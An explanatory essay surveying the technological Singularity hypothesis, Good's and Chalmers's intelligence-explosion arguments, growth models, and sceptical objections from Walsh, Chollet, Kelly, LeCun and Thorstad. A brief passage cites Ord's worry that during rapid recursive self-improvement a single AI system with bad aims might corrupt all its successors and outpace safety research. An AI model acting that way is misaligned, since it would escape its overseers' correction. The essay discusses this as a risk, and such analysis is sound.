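# Doubts about a Technological Singularity and the Case for Restraint in Pursuing It

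## What the Singularity hypothesis claims

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change outruns human understanding and control. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it. They argue that once machines can design machines, each generation will build a more capable successor, and progress will become too fast for people to follow or direct.

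In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could produce one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word in a 1983 opinion article and in a 1993 essay that made it widely known, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The word comes from mathematics, where a quantity has a singularity at a given moment if it grows past every finite value as that moment approaches.

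Two related terms are recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, link all three causally, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and the Singularity as the state in which the process ends. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. He includes everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, even if the gains quickly fizzle out. Someone who uses the term this way can accept that recursive self-improvement has begun and still deny that anything dramatic will follow. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine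 intelligence as machines design better machines. It would end in superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.

### Three ideas under one name

People who say "the Singularity" may mean different things. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who distinguishes three schools of thought. Yudkowsky associates accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good.

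Kurzweil argues that progress has sped up over history because people use the tools of each stage to build the next, a pattern he named the law of accelerating returns. He expects machines to match people at one stage and far surpass them at a later one. Extrapolating from this pattern, he forecast in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity would come by 2045, and he repeated both forecasts in 2024. Chalmers objected that Kurzweil's date for human-level AI relied on an estimate of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain, and he thought that most neuroscientists found such estimates overoptimistic. AI companies have since used machine learning and have not needed to copy a brain, so the objection now counts against Kurzweil's reasoning more than against his date.

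In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that prediction would reach a limit at "a point where our models must be discarded". Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection can work on it, he argued, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future.

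Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He thought such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, a very close coupling of people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Good's claim of an intelligence explosion is about a feedback loop. It does not depend on a long historical trend or on whether anyone can predict the outcome.

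Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the three pictures conflict, and he had a point. A curve smooth enough to yield the date 2045 is hard to reconcile with a horizon past which nobody can predict, or with a sudden upswing once machines take over their own design. Because the pictures differ, evidence against one may not count against the others. If computer chips stopped improving, Kurzweil's curve would be doubtful, but a loop of self-improvement driven by better software could still start. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", and most of the later argument has been about that.

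### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

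Good attached to that last sentence the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but Chalmers leaves it out. Good did not pursue it far, and he was not an advocate of caution. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

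Nobody built such a machine by the date Good predicted, and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021 also failed. These failures are a reason to distrust the next date, but they do little to weaken Good's argument, which is that an explosion would follow if such a machine existed. The weak point is his claim that it would "unquestionably" follow. Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not that its successor will be better by a worthwhile margin, that the successor will arrive quickly, or that the margins will hold up over many rounds.

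### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out to make the missing steps explicit, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. He used three levels. AI, in his notation, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

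1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is much slower than most enthusiasts expect. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

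Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it much faster. Several philosophers have denied that a computer could think or understand. John Searle held that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He concedes that human-level AI may be impossible if some non-physical process helps to drive human behaviour and nobody can reproduce it, but he thinks the evidence for such a process is thin.

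The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people create AI, because some methods of producing intelligence cannot be extended to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people cannot produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a less faithful one. But if a machine learning algorithm yields a human-level system, engineers can probably get a better one by improving the algorithm or running it for longer. The industry took this route, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

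The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument restated as a mathematical induction. The first system that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount δ. If that system can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

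Recursive self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences in ability between people already produce large differences in what they design (he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person), so a 10% gain might well lead to a next step of more than 10%. This argument gives some support to the hypothesis, but it isn't based on measurements.

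A second worry is that "intelligence" may not name one measurable thing. Even if it does, the scale is partly a matter of choice, so an argument that succeeds on one scale can fail on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers responds with an argument that doesn't rely on the word. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. If programming ability explodes, whatever is linked to it explodes too. Chalmers admits that the strength of these links is an open question, though he finds a link to science more plausible than a link to happiness.

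This gives him a list of the ways in which an intelligence explosion might fail to happen.

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near an upper limit of intelligence, or may be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Some ability may amplify itself without carrying along the abilities that matter.
- **Defeaters.** Systems may have the capacity to go on and not use it. Situational defeaters are disasters such as a nuclear war, or shortages of energy, money or other resources. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where people or machines simply do not want to create the next generation, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

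Chalmers concluded that the case for an intelligence explosion, absent defeaters, holds up at first sight, and that the most likely defeaters are motivational. In the best-known defence of the hypothesis, then, restraint is already the likeliest thing to stop the Singularity. But Chalmers doubted that prevention could work indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent a Singularity, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

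### A growth equation

Good and Chalmers argue in words, and words do not settle how fast the loop would run. Economists and computer scientists who model it usually begin with one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is some measure of AI capability, $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it rises, and $k$ is a constant. The returns exponent $r$ determines how that speed depends on the current level of capability. Doubling capability doubles the speed of further progress if $r$ is 1 and quadruples it if $r$ is 2. If $r$ is 0, capability has no effect on the speed, and if $r$ is negative, progress slows as capability rises.

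Doubling times show this behaviour most clearly. To double, $A$ has to grow by its own size at a speed proportional to $A^r$, which takes time proportional to $A^{1-r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes two years.

| Returns exponent r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
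|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | about 2,000 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 150 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 28 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 15 years | 30 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 4 years | 4 years |

When the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes two years. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential, though it never stops. Above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and the curve becomes vertical, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table also shows why people argue about the exponent. Over a thousandfold rise, the times for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by years, but anyone measuring real AI progress with noisy data would have trouble telling the two apart,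 even though only 1.1 eventually leads to a singularity. Most economic work on the question is about where $r$ comes from and whether each trip round the loop can keep getting shorter.

The bottom row is a famous example that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems do the research that makes this happen. The same artificial researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and the one after that a quarter. The doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, and they approach year 4 without ever passing it. In the equation this is $r = 2$ with $k = 1/4$ and a starting value of 1.

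That version is Ord's simplification, and Yudkowsky used the same series in 1996 before he dropped the argument. Solomonoff's own calculation treated spending more carefully. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and that progress speeds up in proportion as machines enlarge the community. If a year's spending buys, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has, infinity comes after 4.62 years. A tenth of that spending gives 11.11 years, and a hundredth gives 21.51. The equations do not account for research getting harder as it proceeds. Solomonoff knew that his result depended on computing continuing to get cheaper at an exponential rate, and that this had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based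 on performance of the past" that inventions not yet in sight would continue the trend.

Proponents think the growth curve may fit well for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude of capability, until a limit that the equation leaves out takes effect, such as a ceiling on intelligence, a shortage of energy, or a minimum time for building the next system. Solomonoff did not expect the curve to reach infinity, because an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold over the eleven years. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. Even Kurzweil doubted it, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Chalmers adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stops well short of infinity could still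 far exceed human intelligence.

Kurzweil preferred a different equation, in which the speed of progress is proportional to $A \log A$. Growth is then faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord emphasizes this in-between case, which shows that acceleration beyond the exponential need not end in a singularity. A reader of the models could easily conclude that it must, because in the power-law equation every exponent above 1 leads to one.

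The distinction matters for claims that the singularity has already arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential is the case $r = 1$, in which the model has no singularity. Altman's remark makes sense as a statement of Kurzweil's idea, or of the loose sense in which very fast change has unpredictable results, but not as a report of an intelligence explosion.

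### Will it happen, and should it be pursued?

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, splits the debate into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. The split is useful because a person can think that an explosion is possible without thinking that it would be hostile to people, or that nobody could prevent it. (Vinge thought that nobody could.) For anyone deciding what to do, the theses come down to whether a Singularity will happen and whether people should pursue it. The answers to these two questions are independent enough that people hold every combination of them.

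Good thought that the Singularity would happen and that people should hurry to bring it about, and Kurzweil has looked forward to it for decades. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also took it seriously, but in 2000 he called for giving up the research that leads to it. Although Jeff Hawkins founded a company to build machine intelligence, he has said that a self-improving machine would run into the limits of how big and fast computers can get and that "there would be no singularity".

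People who doubt the Singularity but still favour restraint are easier to overlook. Some of them object to the harms of the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Ord comes close to this position from the technical side. He mainly argues that growth towards a vertical line is harder to achieve than recent models imply. But he also points out that a self-improvement loop that only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. Among the risks he lists at that speed are that safety research and public understanding would fall behind, and that a single AI system with bad aims might corrupt all of its successors. He writes that these risks could be strong reasons against pursuing recursive self-improvement, and might warrant speed limits, enforced pauses or bans on certain approaches.

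## The view that intelligence cannot be raised without limit

The growth equations assume that machines can be intelligent and can keep becoming more so, which some opponents of the Singularity dispute. A few philosophers have denied that a machine could think at all. Other sceptics expect machines to outdo people at many things, but argue that intelligence is too closely tied to bodies, surroundings or particular tasks to grow without limit.

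### Could a machine think?

From the 1960s onward, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in following rules. He thought a practised driver responds to a situation as a whole, using know-how that comes from having a body and years of practice and that nobody can write down as a list of instructions. His target was programs that manipulated explicit symbols, then the main approach to AI. Chalmers replies that a brain that does not follow symbolic rules may still be a mechanism, perhaps one like a neural network, and that people could build machines of the same kind, as they have since done. Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic programs, but his objection to explicit rules has little force against neural networks.

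J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas held that every machine is such a system, but that a person can see the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The usual reply is that a person can see the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a mind. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right about the brain, people could in principle build a machine that uses the same quantum processes, and Good's argument does not require an ordinary computer. This reply shows only that such a machine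 is possible, and it might take a very long time to build.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers read like a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

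Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right, but Chalmers's measure of intelligence avoids the question because it is based only on behaviour. Suppose someone passes the room a request to design a better room, and the resulting design works. The better room can then produce a still better design, whether or not anything inside it understands Chinese or engineering. Searle's argument matters more to the question of whether a superintelligence would have experiences.

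### Walsh's arguments against a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines will surpass human intelligence, which in the mid-2010s he thought was 30 or 40 years away. He doubts that their intelligence will then grow rapidly on its own, and suggests that people might have to do much of the painful work of programming any superhuman intelligence themselves.

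Walsh first disputes the argument from speed, which proponents often base on electronic circuits being much faster than neurons. A dog that thought a thousand times faster, he argues, would still not play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Hawkins has made a similar objection about training. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and answers on an online forum, includes the reply that many copies of a machine could learn in different places at once and share what they learn.

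The example of the fast-thinking dog is a good reply to the claim that faster chips alone will produce intelligence, because a faster dog would only do sooner what dogs can already do. It is a poor reply to Good's argument, which concerns a machine that can already design machines. Running that machine faster would let it do the work of an AI researcher sooner.

Walsh then asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are not special, and it isn't clear whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. In an excerpt from his book *2062* on Scroll.in, he adds that the threshold could lie well above the human level, in which case people might not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it. Walsh is right that nothing guarantees a threshold at the human level. But that level is worth watching because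 humans currently do most of the design work, and a machine that does it as well as they do can add to the workforce or replace it. Chalmers also notes that the loop could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, if it were good enough at designing its successors.

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that the ability to do a task differs from the ability to get better at it. The Chinese company Baidu built a system, Deep Speech 2, that transcribed Mandarin better than people. This skill did not help the system learn Mandarin faster or improve its underlying deep-learning algorithm, which people improved by thinking hard.

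This is true of speech recognition, because designing a learning algorithm doesn't involve transcribing Mandarin. A model that programs well is a different case, since writing software is a large part of that work. Walsh could answer that writing good code is not the same as having a good idea for a new algorithm, and that question is still open. But his remark in *2062* that nobody had built a self-improving machine no longer holds if self-improvement is meant in Ord's broad sense.

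Walsh's argument from diminishing returns relies on the same kind of halving series that worried Chalmers, and only data on real research can show whether progress follows such a series. His argument from limits is more general. No machine can send a signal faster than light, and complex systems sometimes have limits that nobody would have predicted from their parts. For example, primates with bigger brains live in bigger groups, a pattern that implies a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have a similar limit. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think people have reached it, but he sees little reason to think it is far above them.

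Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently brought intelligence close to its maximum. That seems right, though it doesn't show how far above human ability the limit is. A limit would be very reassuring only if it were low, such as twice human ability rather than a million times.

### Problems that speed cannot solve

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the best known exact methods need about $2^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$, so each extra unit of size doubles the work. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, a machine a thousand times faster can solve problems only about 10 units larger in the same time. The table starts with a computer that can handle size 50 in the time available.

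| Steps needed | Original computer | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 50 | about 1,580 | 50,000 |
| $n^3$ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| $2^n$ | 50 | about 60 | about 70 |

If computing speed grows exponentially, the largest solvable $n$ in the bottom row grows only linearly. Some problems, called undecidable, have no general method of solution, however fast the computer.

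The arithmetic is correct, but an intelligence explosion would rarely require exact solutions to the hardest cases. A delivery company can use a short route without proof that it is the shortest. Nobody has worked out perfect play in Go, yet programs play it far better than any person. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory mainly concern fully general solutions as problems become very large. People do science despite facing the same mathematical limits. To surpass them, a machine has to find better approximations than they do, or find them sooner.

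Walsh grants that much of AI consists of heuristics, shortcuts that usually work, but replies that their quality has limits too. Computer scientists have shown that, under standard assumptions, finding even a good approximation is impractical for some problems. Walsh's argument depends on designing better AI being one of these problems, but he doesn't show that it is.

One version of the argument does weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. If each further unit of machine ability needed twice as much computing as the last, exponential growth in computing would produce only steady growth in ability. Even then, each unit might make a large difference. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that critics overlook the nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. A chess player who is slightly better in most positions will win many more games than she loses.

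### Chollet and the intelligence of civilisations

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

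Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life, and he doubted that a human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied with a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a single kind of coin and poor for most others. A rule from the mathematician Laplace instead estimates the chance of heads, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, as

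$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a two-thirds chance of heads. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin, and it also adapts to every other coin. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, in that order, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss.

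No method is best in every possible world. But the no free lunch theorem gives worlds without any pattern the same weight as worlds with one, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky is right that in such a world some methods are more general than others, and that a human is more general than an octopus.

Chollet also argued that a brain's surroundings limit what it can achieve. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. He therefore thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Yudkowsky answered that the range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could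 walk on the Moon. This reply removes Chollet's evidence for a low limit on intelligence, but it does not show that the limit is high.

Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, in the books, mathematics, computers and science that billions of people have built up over thousands of years. No individual could build an AI alone, and he reasoned that a superhuman AI would likewise contribute to civilisation but, like a single person, could not create something greater than itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts.

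Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over many generations. He also cites a match in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of opponents coordinating online, as evidence that a thousand brains that communicate by talking are much less than a thousand times as good as one.

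But Go is an unusually easy case. The rules are exact, practice games are inexpensive, and the program finds out who won as soon as a game ends. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow before seeing the result of an experiment. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go differs sharply from the problems people solve in general, and asked why anyone should think so. A fair answer, at least for much of science, is that feedback is slower and more expensive. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the biggest ones are slow and expensive.

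Chollet's claim has another problem. Even if civilisations rather than individuals build AI, their members need not all be people. A million copies of one AI system, dividing up the work and reading each other's results, would have many of the features that Chollet thinks an individual lacks.

Finally, Chollet argued that self-improving loops are common and do not explode. Science gives scientists better tools, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before. He held that bottlenecks and counter-reactions always build up, so progress becomes linear or levels off. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified machine. This is the weakest part of his reply, because he offered no measurement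 to show that the cause was bureaucracy rather than the difficulty of the problems. He also guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their field only about 50 times. That would still be an enormous change, but in making this guess he conceded much of what Chollet said about bottlenecks.

### Kelly and the missing scale

The writer Kevin Kelly went further than Chollet, arguing in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly expected machines to have their own mixtures of strengths, resulting in many new kinds of mind but none better than humans at everything. He thought this was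 inevitable because engineering always involves trade-offs, and a tool that does everything isn't especially good at any of it.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds Kelly's case unconvincing. Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but little follows from that. Something can be better on every scale at once, and a collection of specialised machines can outdo people even if none of them is good at everything. Kelly observes that machines as a class beat human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine does all three. Chalmers had already restated the singularity argument so that it needs only one self-amplifying ability, such as programming. Kelly's list of possible minds also includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

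Kelly's better argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. However clever physicists became, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and cells take time to grow. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a model. A researcher chooses one hypothesis at a time to test. With probability $\beta$, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random, which succeeds with probability $r$. The chance of a productive test is therefore

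$$\beta + (1-\beta)r$$

If half of all hypotheses are productive, a perfect chooser ($\beta = 1$) is only about 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one ($\beta = 0.1$). As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 10 times. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in a world where tests are slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital world where each test is 100 times quicker.

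The model shows why a brilliant chemist still has to wait for the reaction. But its cap on intelligence is partly an assumption, because $\beta$ cannot exceed 1 and a cleverer researcher in the model can't design a faster test, run several at once, or learn more from each result. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the bottleneck, and a good deal of AI research is digital. Thinkism is therefore a stronger objection to predictions of instant cancer cures than to predictions of software that improves software.

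### What the newest systems have changed

Several of these sceptics supported their arguments with descriptions of AI that are now out of date. In 2017 Chollet wrote that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests how well a system learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples. GPT-3 solved none in 2020. OpenAI's o3 model solved about three-quarters in December 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and newer models have come close to a full score. The foundation has released harder versions, and scores on those have risen too. AI systems have also begun to prove results that research mathematicians had left open. The same model can often also write programs and solve puzzles, so Kelly's rule that a general tool must be mediocre looks doubtful.

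Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in what AI systems can do, as opposed to the resources that go into them. There is now some evidence of such growth. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and that length has grown exponentially for years. Kelly could still object that task length is only one measure of ability among many.

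These results show that the limit is higher than many sceptics thought, but not how high it is. They also don't establish whether skill at puzzles and proofs will carry over to work that depends on slow experiments.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is not impressed by the scores or the method. He left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026 he accepted that they excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is far less predictable. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car fully drives itself, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The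 Korea Times, 2026) describes his alternative, "world models", which would learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of actions.

LeCun supports this with a calculation in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which take up 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in at least as much data as the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. The comparison gives his view some support, but it can't show that a mind needs all that visual data, because much of it is repetitive and children who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as others.

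If LeCun is right, language models will not reach human-level intelligence on their own, and forecasts that assume they will are too early. But he accepts that they can program and do mathematics, which are among the skills that AI research most needs. A system that cannot fold laundry could still help design its successor, perhaps including the world model that LeCun wants to build.

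## The view that AI research will meet diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Other sceptics accept that AI can help to improve AI, but deny that the gains will compound fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Because their objection is about rates of growth, evidence from other kinds of research bears on it, and economists have tried to test it.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater than a person's. In one model of such growth, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine becomes a thousand times more intelligent within 17.9 months and infinitely intelligent at 18. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim starts out very improbable,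 so its defenders need to give many good reasons to believe it, beyond showing that it is physically possible.

That demand is fair for Bostrom's curve, but it has less force against someone who claims only that AI will make AI research several times faster for a few years. It also establishes only who has to produce evidence, so Thorstad's case depends mostly on his other reasons.

### Ideas that get harder to find

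Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Many social scientists think ideas get harder to find in the same way. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

Computer chips are the example closest to AI. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose figures Thorstad uses, found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The productivity of chip research therefore halved about every ten years.

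AI researchers may not escape this decline. Thorstad grants that a machine would find it easier than a person to master everything its predecessors knew, one of the things that slows human science. But he argues that the decline comes from the problem itself, because the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever does the research. He seems right about this, though more discoveries may be easy for a machine than for a person. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI systems are unusually good at making easy discoveries because they combine great persistence with an ability to connect ideas from many fields. An AI would then easily make discoveries that people missed for lack of patience, which would postpone diminishing returns without removing them.

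In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave a different version of the argument. He said that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, because each advance requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. He called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, since the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes. He thought that most of the brain is made up of a limited number of patterns repeated many times.

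Much of that exchange was about how soon scientists would understand the brain, but AI developers have not had to wait for that. They don't even understand in much detail how their own systems work. Allen's brake has therefore not stopped AI where he expected it to. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that takes up his phrase, describes a different source of friction. It argues that the more computing power and AI agents a developer puts to work on a problem, the more loss and repetition there will be.

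### Growth that levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued in 2012 that exponential growth in the real world is usually the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve has the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is a ceiling. When $A$ is 1% of the ceiling, it grows 99% as fast as a true exponential would. At half the ceiling, it grows half as fast. Someone with only the early data cannot tell the two curves apart.

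Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that, if the pattern continued, population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would flatten out around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good warning against extending growth curves, but it also shows that accelerating growth can last a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, found that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. The pattern broke when people began to have fewer children, a change the model did not include.

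If progress follows an S-curve, forecasters have a reason to expect a ceiling, but they can't tell from that alone how high it is. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows such a curve but expects a new technology to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

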